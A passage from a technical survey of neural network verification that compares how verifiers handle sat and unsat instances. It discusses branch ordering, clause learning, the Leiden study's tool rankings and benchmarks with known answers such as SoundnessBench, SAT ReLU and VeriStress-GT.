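| cifar100 | 119 | 121 | 126 | 131 | 168 |
| tinyimagenet | 135 | 138 | 140 | 144 | 157 |

Zhou and colleagues count only unsat answers in these comparisons, so the gains don't show how clipping affects the search for counterexamples. Clipping could well help that search too. For the two-neuron classifier at ε = 0.8, the first bound is −0.2 − x₁, so every counterexample has x₁ ≥ −0.2. Clipping to that range removes 37.5% of the box but no counterexamples. Counterexamples then fill 10.6% of the box instead of 6.6%, and the region where PGD gets stuck shrinks from 25% of the box to 2.5%.

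### Which branch to open first

As in the hand calculation, the order in which a verifier visits branches matters mainly for sat instances. A verifier with mediocre bounds can still solve these quickly if one of the first branches it visits contains a counterexample.

Suppose a verifier has 2,000 branches to examine and finds a counterexample as soon as it reaches a branch that contains one. If no branch does, it examines all 2,000 in any order. If exactly one does, a random order takes about 1,000 branches on average, and if 20 do, about 95. Always choosing the best branch first would therefore make the search about a thousand times faster when one branch contains a counterexample, but no faster when none does. On a GPU the gain can be smaller, because order doesn't matter when a verifier bounds all open branches in one batch.

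Zhang, Bandara and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees*, present a verifier called Oliva that tries to supply such a guide. It gives each open branch a score for how likely it is to contain a counterexample:

λ · depth/K + (1 − λ) · bound/lowest bound

Depth is the number of splits so far, K is the number of ReLUs in the network, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two terms. A very negative bound raises the score, and so does depth, because a deep branch has fewer relaxed neurons and its negative bound is therefore less likely to result from the relaxation alone.

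In their small example, the first split gives two branches with bounds of −1.8 and −2. A verifier that takes branches in the order they arise splits both and finds a counterexample after bounding seven problems. Oliva splits the branch at −2 first and finds a counterexample after bounding five.

The score can be misleading because a loose relaxation also produces negative bounds. In the hand calculation at ε = 0.5, the branch with h₁ active had a bound of −0.1 but contained no counterexample. One version of Oliva always follows the higher-scoring branch. Another uses simulated annealing, which often picks lower-scoring branches at first and does so less as the search goes on. ABONN, an earlier method from some of the same researchers, used Monte Carlo tree search with the same kind of score. Zhang and colleagues argue that annealing has an advantage when a search fails, because rerunning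 it with a new random seed explores the tree differently.

Zhang and colleagues tested Oliva on 690 instances from five MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. Its largest speed-up across both sat and unsat instances was 25 times on MNIST and 80 times on CIFAR-10, but these maxima don't describe a typical query. They report that Oliva was particularly efficient on sat instances. On unsat instances, they expect only that the new order won't slow verification significantly. Ladner and colleagues list both tree search and stochastic search among the ideas behind ACT, a 2026 competition entry.

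For some sat instances, gradient attacks find no counterexample. Huan Zhang's *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks* describes an attack for these instances that searches over the states of the ReLUs instead of only following an input's gradient. The attack can drop an unpromising branch without proving that it contains no counterexample, because an attack doesn't have to prove anything. It was tested on instances that no verifier had proved robust and for which neither PGD with 1,000 steps and 500 restarts nor AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, had found a counterexample. It was faster than giving the integer-programming encoding to a solver and often found more counterexamples. α,β-CROWN now includes this attack.

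### Learning from closed branches in NeuralSAT

When α,β-CROWN closes a branch without using BICCOS, it gets no information about the other branches. NeuralSAT can use a closed branch to get information about others, through a technique from SAT solvers, the programs that decide whether a formula of "and", "or" and "not" can be true. Kaulen and colleagues describe NeuralSAT's design as conflict-driven clause learning combined with a theory solver that computes bounds on the network.

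NeuralSAT treats the state of each ReLU as a true-or-false variable. Suppose it closes the branch where ReLUs 1 and 2 are active and ReLU 3 is inactive, and finds that the contradiction didn't depend on ReLU 1. It can then record a clause:

ReLU 2 is inactive, or ReLU 3 is active

Later, in the branch where ReLU 1 is inactive, making ReLU 2 active forces ReLU 3 to be active, so the solver skips the inactive case for ReLU 3 without computing a bound. A clause that mentions fewer ReLUs rules out more of the tree.

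BICCOS can express the same clause as a cutting plane. With MIPVerify's 0-1 variables, where 1 means active, the clause becomes a₂ ≤ a₃. This inequality also restricts the relaxation before either variable is fixed, so it can tighten bounds as well as rule out branches.

Clause learning mainly helps with unsat answers, because each clause records a region that contains no counterexample. On a sat instance, it can keep the solver from searching such regions, but the solver still has to find the counterexample elsewhere, and NeuralSAT also relies on attacks to do that. NeuralSAT's ACAS Xu results in 2026 fit this pattern, since the three instances it missed were all sat, but three are too few to show that clause learning is the reason.

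## The Leiden study of 79 networks: rankings with and without sat instances

A verifier that is good at finding counterexamples can solve as many instances in total as one that is good at proofs. König and colleagues, most of them at Leiden University, ran eight complete verifiers on 79 image classifiers from earlier research. They ranked the verifiers first by all solved instances and then by unsat answers alone. The order hardly changed on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 the last-place verifier moved up to third.

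### Eight tools with default settings

The collection has 41 MNIST networks and 38 CIFAR-10 networks. For each network, the researchers took 100 images and tested whether it was robust around each one at ε = 0.012, for a total of 7,900 instances. They then extended the test to nine radii from 0.004 to 0.04. The experiments used about 16 years of CPU time and one year of GPU time.

Five of the tools run on CPUs: Marabou, Neurify, nnenum, VeriNet and BaBSB, a version of Bunel and colleagues' branch and bound. The other three, BaDNB, β-CROWN and MN-BaB, use a GPU. The study left out Reluplex because Marabou had superseded it, and MIPVerify because DNNV, the common interface for the CPU tools, didn't support robustness queries for it.

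Each query had a time limit of 3,600 seconds. CPU tools ran on one core with 3 GB of memory, and GPU tools had a whole graphics card. All eight tools ran with default settings, because König and colleagues wanted to measure the performance a user gets without tuning. In VNN-COMP, by contrast, developers see the benchmarks in advance and adapt their tools to them.

Plain ReLU networks, without max-pooling layers, are the only kind that all eight tools can handle, even in principle. The study has 25 of these for each dataset, and the figures below are for those 50 networks unless stated otherwise.

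### The same radius, opposite mixes

At ε = 0.012, the three GPU tools together settled more than 90% of the instances on both datasets:

| | Sat | Unsat | Unsolved | Sat share of solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 128 | 2,180 | 192 | 5.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2,262 | 102 | 136 | 95.7% |

A radius of 0.012 is about three of the 255 steps in a pixel's brightness. That is small for MNIST, where most of the adversarially trained networks in the collection were trained to withstand changes of 0.1 or 0.3. Their CIFAR-10 counterparts were trained with changes of 2/255 or 8/255 (about 0.008 or 0.031), so the same radius is a serious test for them.

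As a result, the number of solved instances mostly measures how well a verifier proves robustness on MNIST and how well it finds counterexamples on CIFAR-10. A tool that found every counterexample in the table and proved nothing would have solved 2,262 CIFAR-10 instances, more than β-CROWN (1,828) or MN-BaB (1,639). It would have solved only 128 MNIST instances.

An earlier version of the study shows how a single total can hide the difference between sat and unsat results. *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in CPU-based Local Robustness Verification*, presented by König, Bosman and colleagues at a workshop in February 2023, reported the results of the five CPU tools without separating the two answers. On CIFAR-10, Neurify led with 915 solved instances and nnenum came last with 76. In the journal version, only 20 of Neurify's answers were unsat, compared with 26 of nnenum's. Those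 26 were all the CIFAR-10 instances that any of the five tools proved robust.

The radius also affects the mix of sat and unsat instances, since a larger box can turn unsat instances into sat ones but never the reverse. Over the radii studied, however, the dataset mattered much more. Sat answers, calculated as all answers minus unsat answers, made up 4.5% of β-CROWN's total on MNIST at ε = 0.012 and 7.8% over all nine radii. For BaDNB on CIFAR-10, they made up 96.1% and 94.8%.

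König and colleagues also ran nnenum and VeriNet on the MNIST networks at a much larger radius, ε = 0.2. Their error counts imply that the number of instances solved fell from 1,754 to 595 for nnenum, but only from 1,799 to 1,434 for VeriNet. VeriNet has a built-in gradient search for counterexamples, so it probably returned fewer unsat answers and more sat answers, though the published counts for this test don't separate the two.

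### Crediting a tool for what the others can't solve

If two tools solve the same 1,000 instances, a user gains nothing by installing both. König and colleagues therefore used two measures of what each tool adds to a portfolio, a set of tools that run in parallel on every instance. Write s(V) for the number of instances that at least one tool in the set V solves. The marginal contribution of a tool v is the drop in that number when v leaves:

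MC(v) = s(V) − s(V without v)

In other words, it is the number of instances that only v solves. Take three tools and five instances, of which three are sat and two are unsat:

| Tool | Sat 1 | Sat 2 | Sat 3 | Unsat 1 | Unsat 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | solved | solved | solved | solved | – |
| B | solved | solved | – | solved | – |
| C | – | – | – | solved | solved |

All three together solve five instances. Removing only A or only C leaves four solved, and removing only B leaves five, so the marginal contributions of A, B and C are 1, 0 and 1.

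B gets no credit even though it would be a good replacement for A. The Shapley value, a measure from game theory, corrects for this by adding the tools to the portfolio one at a time, counting the new instances each one adds, and averaging over every possible order. A adds four instances in the two orders where it comes first, three when only C precedes it, and one in each of the other three orders. The average is (4 + 4 + 3 + 1 + 1 + 1)/6 = 14/6, or about 2.33.

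A shortcut is to give each of the k tools that solve an instance 1/k of the credit, because each is equally likely to be the first of them to join. B gets 1/2 for each of its two sat instances and 1/3 for the unsat one, about 1.33 in total.

| Tool | Solved | MC | Shapley | Solved, unsat only | MC, unsat only | Shapley, unsat only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 | 2.33 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 |
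| B | 3 | 0 | 1.33 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 1.33 | 2 | 1 | 1.33 |

A leads when all answers count, and C leads when only unsat answers do.

The study's results show why one measure isn't enough to compare verifiers. Among the GPU tools on MNIST at ε = 0.012, β-CROWN solved the most instances (2,247), but its marginal contribution was zero because BaDNB or MN-BaB also solved each of them. Its Shapley value, 966, was still the highest of the three. Among the CPU tools, BaBSB solved the fewest instances (358), but these included 23 that none of the other four tools solved. VeriNet solved 1,799, including only 16 that no other CPU tool solved.

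König and colleagues mostly report relative values, which divide each tool's figure by the sum over all tools. A tool's relative marginal contribution can therefore rise because the other tools' contributions shrink, even if it solves no more instances.

### The ranking without sat answers

To compare all eight tools fairly, König and colleagues cut the GPU tools' time limit by a factor of 46.9, to about 77 seconds, because a suitable GPU machine cost 46.9 times as much to rent as a CPU machine. This made little difference to most totals at ε = 0.012. β-CROWN lost two MNIST instances, and BaDNB lost 115 of its 2,332 on CIFAR-10.

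The next table covers MNIST over all nine radii. The last two columns give relative marginal contributions.

| Tool | Solved | Unsat | Share, all answers | Share, unsat only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-CROWN | 18,907 | 17,433 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| MN-BaB | 17,601 | 16,588 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| VeriNet | 15,800 | 14,317 | 0.24 | 0.00 |
| nnenum | 15,144 | 14,601 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Marabou | 9,457 | 9,290 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
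| BaDNB | 9,455 | 8,059 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Neurify | 8,206 | 6,992 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| BaBSB | 3,716 | 2,303 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Without the sat instances, nnenum overtakes VeriNet in number of instances solved, and the ranking is otherwise unchanged. The contributions change much more. VeriNet's share falls from 0.24 to zero, so almost all the instances that only it had solved were sat. It still proved 14,317 instances, but other tools proved nearly all of those too.

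Marabou's share rose from 0.44 to 0.61 for the same reason. It had the same unique proofs as before (instances that no other tool solved), but they made up a larger part of a smaller total. Removing the shares of VeriNet and Neurify leaves about 0.71 of the original total, and 0.44/0.71 is about 0.62, which matches the new figure apart from rounding. Marabou still had more unique proofs than the other seven tools combined, although it solved only half as many instances as β-CROWN. Among the CPU tools, its contribution grew steeply with the radius.

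At ε = 0.012 alone, the same comparison uses very few instances. The published MNIST shares (0.71 for MN-BaB, 0.12 for BaDNB, and 0.06 each for Marabou, Neurify and VeriNet) are consistent with counts of 12, 2, 1, 1 and 1 instances. If these counts are correct, VeriNet's share drops to zero at this radius because it loses a single sat instance.

On CIFAR-10, the numbers of solved instances change as well:

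| Tool | Solved | Unsat | Share, all answers | Share, unsat only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaDNB | 20,408 | 1,069 | 0.48 | 0.63 |
| β-CROWN | 16,997 | 866 | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| MN-BaB | 14,581 | 144 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Neurify | 8,173 | 168 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| VeriNet | 7,674 | 177 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Marabou | 3,651 | 60 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| BaBSB | 2,690 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| nnenum | 744 | 223 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

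About 99% of MN-BaB's answers were sat. When sat instances are excluded, MN-BaB drops from third place to sixth and adds nothing to a portfolio that contains BaDNB and β-CROWN. At ε = 0.012, excluding them reduces its share from 0.28 to zero. nnenum, running on a single CPU core, proved more instances than MN-BaB did on a GPU.

König and colleagues also report Shapley values for these joint rankings, but some of them don't fit the study's own definition. nnenum solved 15,144 of the 22,500 MNIST instances. Even if every other tool had also solved all of those, nnenum would get an eighth of the credit for them, or at least 8% of the total, but the table lists 3%. The values in the separate CPU and GPU tables do fit the definition, so the error seems to be limited to the joint analysis. For the joint rankings, the counts and marginal contributions are safer evidence.

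### Two reasons for counting only unsat

König and colleagues give two reasons for the second ranking. One is that several of the tools search for counterexamples mainly to stop early if they find one, so unsat instances show how well a tool can establish robustness when no counterexample exists. The other is that robustness measures such as adversarial accuracy are computed from the share of unsat instances, so a tool that proves more of them gives a more accurate figure.

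BaBSB illustrates the first reason, since it gave 2,690 answers on CIFAR-10 without proving a single instance. Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* that attacks such as PGD often expose non-robust instances quickly, and that robust instances that are hard to prove are more informative.

But sat instances aren't always easy. VeriNet's unique MNIST answers were counterexamples that seven other tools had failed to find within their limits. Over the nine radii, VeriNet gave almost nine times as many sat answers on MNIST as Marabou did (1,483 to 167), but only about one and a half times as many unsat answers. At ε = 0.012, the five CPU tools together reported 169 sat instances, compared with the GPU tools' 128, although the GPU tools settled 395 more instances overall. (Some of the missing ones may belong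 to networks that the GPU tools couldn't process.)

The second reason is only half right, because unsat answers give a lower bound on adversarial accuracy and sat answers give the upper bound, as with MIPVerify. For the 25 CIFAR-10 networks at ε = 0.012, the GPU tools' results put the average adversarial accuracy between 4.1% and 9.5%. The unsat answers alone would have left it between 4.1% and 100%. On MNIST the interval is 87.2% to 94.9%, and the unsat answers narrowed the range far more than the sat answers did.

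An unsat count also leaves out the counterexamples a developer needs to repair a network. And a program that answered "unsat" to everything would come first, despite being wrong on every sat instance.

The study's own labels are open to this risk. König (2025) repeats the analysis in his doctoral thesis, *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, and adds that nobody knows the true answers in advance and that verifiers sometimes disagree. Some of the eight tools don't return counterexamples by default, and he treated the instances concerned as unsat. The counts suggest that this affected at least 28 instances. At ε = 0.012, BaBSB solved 358 MNIST instances, 161 of them unsat, which leaves 197 sat, but the study lists only 169 sat instances for all five CPU tools together. If any of the sat answers missing from that total were correct, a tool that answered unsat on the same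 instance was credited with a wrong answer.

### Unsupported networks and misclassified images

Many instances went unsolved for reasons unrelated to their difficulty. BaDNB left 1,312 MNIST instances unsolved at ε = 0.012, all because of errors rather than timeouts. It solved all 1,188 that it could process, so its low MNIST total reflects which networks it supports. Of the 1,629 MNIST instances that Neurify left unsolved, 1,000 also ended in errors, mostly because it couldn't read the image format those networks use. On CIFAR-10, each of the CPU tools returned such errors for at least 1,400 of the 2,500 instances. nnenum also ran out of memory on 1,024 others and solved only the remaining 76.

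Misclassified images, which are trivially sat at every radius, may also have inflated the sat counts. König and colleagues note that VNN-COMP left such images out, but they don't mention doing so themselves.

One result suggests that the study included misclassified images. On the CIFAR-10 network with max-pooling, MN-BaB answered sat for 64 of the 100 images, in an average of 0.008 seconds, and failed with an error on the other 36. Over nine radii it gave exactly nine times as many answers, 576, all sat. Misclassified images would produce answers like these, which come at once and don't seem to depend on the radius. The CIFAR-10 networks in the 2026 certified-training benchmark misclassify between 15% and 43% of unmodified images. At similar rates, roughly 370 to 1,070 of the 2,262 sat instances in this study would be trivial. The unsat counts would not change, and neither would the adversarial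 accuracies, since a misclassified image counts as a failure either way.

The collection is also less varied than you would expect from the number of networks. Judging by their names, five of the CIFAR-10 networks are simplified versions of others on the list, so the study probably counts some questions twice.

The ranking from the Leiden study is a poor guide to which tool to install today. The tools date from 2022 or earlier, and the version of VeriNet in DNNV lagged behind the standalone one. β-CROWN has since gained clipping and new kinds of cuts, which let it complete more proofs. Tuning also matters. When König and colleagues applied the same measures to the 2022 competition, where developers had adapted their tools, β-CROWN dominated the other GPU tools in every category. They attribute the difference from their own results mainly to their larger and more diverse set of networks.

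### Later studies that separate the answers

Some later papers report sat and unsat results separately, including *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification* (2025), which evaluates ABONN, the tree-search verifier that preceded Oliva. On sat instances, ABONN was clearly faster than ordinary branch and bound, which reached its 1,000-second limit on many CIFAR-10 problems that ABONN solved much sooner. On unsat MNIST instances, the two were almost equally fast, as expected from a method that only changes the order of the search.

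However, ABONN was also faster on unsat CIFAR-10 instances, which the paper calls surprising. The suggested explanation is that the search order influenced which ReLUs the verifier split, which led to a smaller tree. Reporting only a combined total for sat and unsat instances, or testing only sat instances, would have hidden this effect.

Zhang and colleagues give the same kind of breakdown for Oliva. The 2025 competition report by Kaulen and colleagues labels individual instances as sat or unsat in its tables of running times, so readers can compute either ranking themselves.

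## Test sets whose answers are known in advance

In 2023 the α,β-CROWN team proposed a VNN-COMP benchmark of small vision transformers, which are image classifiers built from attention layers. No entrant found a counterexample to any instance, and Marabou answered unsat on all of them. These answers later turned out to be unsound because of a problem in how Marabou used an external solver. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2025) uses the episode to illustrate that most benchmarks lack ground truth, meaning the correct answer to each instance, known independently of any verifier.

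Without ground truth, nobody can tell whether an unsat answer that only one verifier gives comes from a better verifier or from a bug. On the transformer benchmark, which is still in use, ACT answered unsat on all 200 instances in 2026, while α,β-CROWN, in second place, solved 123. ACT may well be right, but the benchmark is poorly suited to exposing wrong unsat answers. Ladner and colleagues repeat a warning from the benchmark's designers that it may not reveal unsound tools, because the designers removed most images for which PGD found a counterexample.

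SobolBox, another 2026 entrant, samples a network's outputs, uses optimisation to look for more extreme ones, and answers unsat if none of them violates the property. It doesn't try to prove these unsat answers, which its developer describes as "high-confidence but unsound". In the competition's regular track, 204 of them counted as correct, and the organisers marked only two of SobolBox's results as incorrect. Because its guesses were usually right, the organisers could hardly use the benchmarks to distinguish them from proofs.

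Troxell and colleagues write that when tools disagree because of numerical tolerances, the competition uses majority voting. The rules in the 2025 report by Kaulen and colleagues and in the 2026 report instead require a valid counterexample, no matter how many tools answered unsat.

### Counterexamples planted during training

SoundnessBench consists of 26 small networks in which its designers planted counterexamples. The designers know that these instances are sat, so a verifier that answers unsat on any of them has a bug.

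The inputs are random lists of 10, 25 or 75 numbers between −1 and 1, and each list has one of two labels chosen at random. For each network, the designers drew 20 inputs such that the boxes around them, with a radius of 0.2 or 0.5, don't overlap. They planted a counterexample in ten of the boxes by moving every coordinate of the input by at least 98% of the radius, which puts the planted point close to a corner. With 25 coordinates, the region around that corner where the point could lie fills only 10⁻⁵⁰ of the box's volume.

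The network then has to misclassify the planted points and classify everything else in the boxes correctly. Training combines a loss for each goal. For a planted point p, with correct class y and wrong class w, the first loss is in essence:

max(0, f_y(p) − f_w(p) + 0.01)

If the correct class scores 0.30 and the wrong one 0.25, the loss is 0.06. It reaches zero once the wrong class leads by 0.01, so it does not push the lead any higher. Zhou and colleagues found that a large lead made the counterexample easier to find with attacks.

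The second loss comes from adversarial training. In each round, PGD searches the boxes for perturbations that fool the network, and the network learns to classify the perturbed inputs correctly. Training only on the latest perturbations tended to undo what the network had learned from earlier ones, so the designers trained on all the perturbations from the last 300 rounds.

Both details mattered in tests on one type of convolutional network. Training with perturbations from only the last one or ten rounds produced no hidden counterexamples. Training with 300 rounds but an ordinary classification loss for the planted points produced an average of at most 1.2 out of ten, compared with between 5.8 and 10 for the full method.

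After training, the designers attacked every planted instance with PGD, using 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps, and with AutoAttack. They kept the 206 of 260 instances on which both attacks failed. On two networks, they measured how far a planted point was from the nearest correctly classified input. The average distance was 0.00026 for a radius of 0.5 and 0.00073 for a radius of 0.2, so the attacks had to hit very thin regions.

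Each network also has ten instances without a planted counterexample, so developers can't assume every answer is sat. Attacks found no counterexamples to these, but their true answers are unknown.

### A bug that two verifiers shared

Zhou and colleagues ran four verifiers on the planted instances, with a limit of 100 seconds each. They tested α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT with two ways of splitting, and Marabou in its 2023 and 2024 versions. The table gives the numbers of false unsat answers, calculated from their percentages.

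| Verifier | Average pooling, 20 instances | Tanh, 18 | Vision transformers, 20 | All others, 148 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, splitting on neurons | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| α,β-CROWN, splitting on inputs | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting on neurons | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting on inputs | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Marabou 2023 | 0 | 10 | 19 | 0 |
| Marabou 2024 | 0 | 0 | unsupported | 0 |
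| PyRAT | 0 | 0 | unsupported | 0 |

An average-pooling layer slides a window across the image and replaces the values inside it with their mean. The stride is the distance the window moves each time. On a row of five values, a window of width three produces three means with a stride of one, but only one mean with a stride of three. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both compute bounds with a library called auto_LiRPA, which worked as if the stride always equaled the window's width. When the two differed, the library returned unsound bounds without warning. Its developers fixed the bug after receiving the test cases.

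Comparing α,β-CROWN with NeuralSAT could not have exposed this bug, because both gave the same wrong answer on many of the instances. A majority vote has the same weakness, because the answers of tools that share a library aren't independent. α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and SuperSimple all use auto_LiRPA.

Marabou's developers suspect that its errors came from how it interacts with Gurobi's quadratic solver, but nobody has established the cause.

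Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because a verifier with a bug can still pass. Zhou and colleagues inserted bugs into α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT and ran them on four of the convolutional networks. One bug shrank the input box and the neurons' ranges towards their values at the original input. The shrinkage had to reach at least 26%, and on one network about 50%, before a verifier wrongly returned unsat on a planted instance. Another bug discarded a random share of the new branches without examining them, and went undetected until that share reached at least 38%.

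A verifier that skipped a third of its branches would therefore have passed. Each split creates two branches, so skipping a third of them leaves an average of 1.33 per split. Unless the bounds close enough of the remaining branches, their number keeps growing and the verifier times out. A timeout doesn't count as an error, so the test would not reveal the bug.

### Hidden counterexamples in the 2026 competition

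VNN-COMP 2026 included a version of SoundnessBench that the α,β-CROWN team proposed, with 60 instances on two networks. The last column shows how many results the organisers marked as incorrect. Each such result lost a verifier as many points as it gained from 15 correct answers.

| Tool | Unsat | Sat | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vibecheck | 14 | 39 | 0 |
| α,β-CROWN | 14 | 45 | 1 |
| PyRAT | 14 | 7 | 0 |
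| n2v (Vanderbilt University) | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| CORA | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 14 | 13 | 8 |

The totals count both false unsat results and sat answers without a valid counterexample as incorrect, so NeuralSAT's eight errors alone don't show that it returned unsat on planted instances.

The counterexamples are no longer well hidden. In the original tests, α,β-CROWN found less than 4% of those planted in each type of plain convolutional network. In 2026 it found counterexamples for 45 of the 60 instances in the new set. This was not a blind test, because the α,β-CROWN team designed the benchmark, but Vibecheck also found 39. The instances are meant to test a tool's proof stage, which the tool never reaches if it finds the counterexample first. Zhou and colleagues anticipated this and recommend training new networks whenever a stronger attack appears.

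### Logical formulas turned into networks

Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester built SAT ReLU, a benchmark that encodes logical formulas as neural networks. 50 of the formulas are known to be satisfiable and 50 are known to be unsatisfiable, so the benchmark's answers don't depend on the strength of current attacks.

The formulas are in a form called 3-SAT. Each clause joins three conditions with "or", each condition says that a variable is true or that it is false, and every clause has to hold. Manino's formulas have between 2 and 100 variables and between one and five times as many clauses. A formula with two clauses is enough to show the encoding:

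(x₁ or x₂ or x₃) and (not x₁ or not x₂ or x₃)

Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false, and let each input vary between 0 and 1. Ladner and colleagues describe a network with one hidden layer that has one ReLU per clause and two per variable, which makes eight here. The following weights fit that description. Each clause gets a ReLU that outputs 1 if the clause fails and 0 if it holds:

g₁ = max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃)

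g₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − 1)

The first output is y₁ = 1 − g₁ − g₂, so it reaches 1 only when neither clause fails. The inputs can also be fractions, which have no logical meaning, so the other six ReLUs measure how far each input is from the nearer of 0 and 1:

dᵢ = max(0, xᵢ) − max(0, 2xᵢ − 1)

The second output is y₂ = d₁ + d₂ + d₃. A counterexample must satisfy y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0, which means every clause holds and every input is exactly 0 or 1.

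| Input (x₁, x₂, x₃) | y₁ | y₂ | Counterexample? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 0 | yes |
| (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | no, the first clause fails |
| (1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | no, the second clause fails |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 1.5 | no, the inputs are fractions |

Each of the two clauses rules out one of the eight true-or-false assignments, and the other six are counterexamples. The formula would be unsatisfiable only if it contained all eight possible clauses on these three variables.

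### Why neither answer is easy in general

The same construction can ask a robustness question. Take the box with centre (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and radius 0.5, and give two classes the scores f_A = 0.5 + y₂ and f_B = y₁. The margin of class A is:

f_A − f_B = g₁ + g₂ + d₁ + d₂ + d₃ − 0.5

The margin is 1 at the centre, so the network assigns class A there. If the formula is satisfiable, a satisfying assignment makes every g and every d zero, and the margin falls to −0.5, so the network is not robust.

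If a formula is unsatisfiable, the margin is at least 0.5 everywhere in the box. When each input of any point in the box is rounded to the nearer of 0 and 1, at least one clause fails at the rounded point. Before rounding, each of that clause's three conditions had a value equal to the d of its variable, so the clause's g was at least 1 minus the sum of those three d's. Adding the d's of all the variables gives at least 1, and subtracting 0.5 leaves at least 0.5. The network is therefore robust exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable.

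The network needs only one ReLU per clause and two per variable, so it is quick to construct. A fast method for finding counterexamples in every ReLU network would also solve every 3-SAT formula quickly, and through 3-SAT every other problem in NP. This is why finding a counterexample is NP-complete, as Katz and colleagues proved in the Reluplex paper. Manino's construction builds on the ReLU components in their proof. The version here shows that a single hidden layer and two classes are enough.

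Proving robustness corresponds to proving a formula unsatisfiable, which is coNP-complete. With 100 variables, the proof must rule out all 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) assignments.

In the 2026 competition, the sat half of SAT ReLU was much easier than the unsat half:

| Tool | Unsat, of 50 | Sat, of 50 | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, NeuralSAT, Bright | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| CORA | 50 | 49 | 1 |
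| PyRAT | 39 | 50 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 31 | 34 | 14 |
| nnenum | 3 | 28 | 0 |
| ACT | 1 | 50 | 0 |
| NNV, n2v | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| SobolBox | 0 | 49 | 0 |
| Agate | 1 | 0 | 42 |

Eight tools found all 50 counterexamples, but three of them (ACT, NNV and n2v) proved at most one instance unsat. Worst-case theory gives no reason to expect such a gap. It probably arises because some of the satisfiable formulas have very many solutions. Each clause excludes an eighth of all assignments, so a random formula with 100 variables has about 2 × 10²⁴ solutions on average if it has 100 clauses, and about 13 if it has 500.

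SuperSimple's 31 correct unsat answers are surprising because it never splits. With the weights above, no sound bound on either output alone can rule out a counterexample. For any 3-SAT formula, setting every input to 0.5 gives y₁ = 1, and any combination of zeros and ones gives y₂ = 0. However, the smallest value of y₂ is exactly zero, so a tiny rounding error could make it appear positive and lead SuperSimple to answer unsat. That answer would be right for unsatisfiable formulas and wrong for satisfiable ones, so rounding errors may also explain some of its 14 incorrect results.

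Agate's errors came instead from a last-minute bug that corrupted the counterexamples it wrote out, as its developer explains in the competition report. The organisers plan to explore scoring benchmarks like this one against their known answers.

### Networks that are robust by construction

VeriStress-GT, a framework by Troxell and colleagues, generates instances that should all be unsat. Each of its nine constructors builds networks that are robust for a particular reason.

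One constructor makes the first layers of the network constant throughout the box. For a single input x between −0.5 and 0.5, these layers compute:

t + max(0, −0.5 − x) + max(0, x − 0.5)

Both maximums are zero everywhere in the box, so the result is always t. Outside the box the result changes. For example, x = 0.8 gives t + 0.3. Doing this for every coordinate maps the whole box to one point. Any network can follow, and the instance is robust if that network classifies the point correctly. Troxell and colleagues added up to 50 wide layers, but the size makes little difference because interval arithmetic also reduces the box to a point. Four of the five verifiers they tested solved all five of these instances, in less than six seconds on average.

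Another constructor uses mutually exclusive activation patterns. It arranges ReLUs in pairs with these inputs:

z₁ = w·x + b₁ and z₂ = −w·x + b₂, where b₁ + b₂ = 2γ > 0

The two always add up to 2γ, so at least one is γ or more. The larger of the two ReLU outputs, r, is therefore at least γ. The correct class's score is the smallest r across all pairs, and every other class scores 0, so the margin is at least γ for every input.

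With one input x between −0.5 and 0.5, w = 1 and γ = 0.1, the pair is max(0, x + 0.1) and max(0, 0.1 − x). Both ReLUs are unstable. Interval arithmetic allows both outputs to be zero at once and gives a lower bound of 0, which proves nothing. The triangle relaxation requires each ReLU's output to be at least as large as its input, so the two outputs add up to at least 0.2 and the larger is at least 0.1.

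That stops working with a second pair. If the pairs depend on different inputs, then r₁ = |x₁| + 0.1 and r₂ = |x₂| + 0.1, and the network computes the smaller one as:

r₁ − max(0, r₁ − r₂)

The difference r₁ − r₂ ranges from −0.5 to 0.5. When both values are 0.1, the triangle relaxation allows the last ReLU to output 0.25 instead of 0, so the lower bound drops to 0.1 − 0.25 = −0.15, although the true minimum is 0.1. The verifier therefore has to split. The benchmark contains networks with up to 128 pairs.

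Troxell and colleagues ran five verifiers on 225 instances, with a limit of 600 seconds each, on a server without GPUs. The table gives the number of correct answers, and a dash means the verifier couldn't process the networks.

| Why the network is robust | Instances | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | PyRAT | Marabou | nnenum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First layers are constant on the box | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | – |
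| One ReLU in each pair is always active | 14 | 13 | 6 | 14 | 2 | – |
| Margin is lowest at a corner, and positive at all corners | 22 | 19 | 19 | 19 | 12 | – |
| Radius is below the exact critical radius | 31 | 19 | 27 | 19 | 19 | 24 |
| Each layer shrinks any change to the input | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
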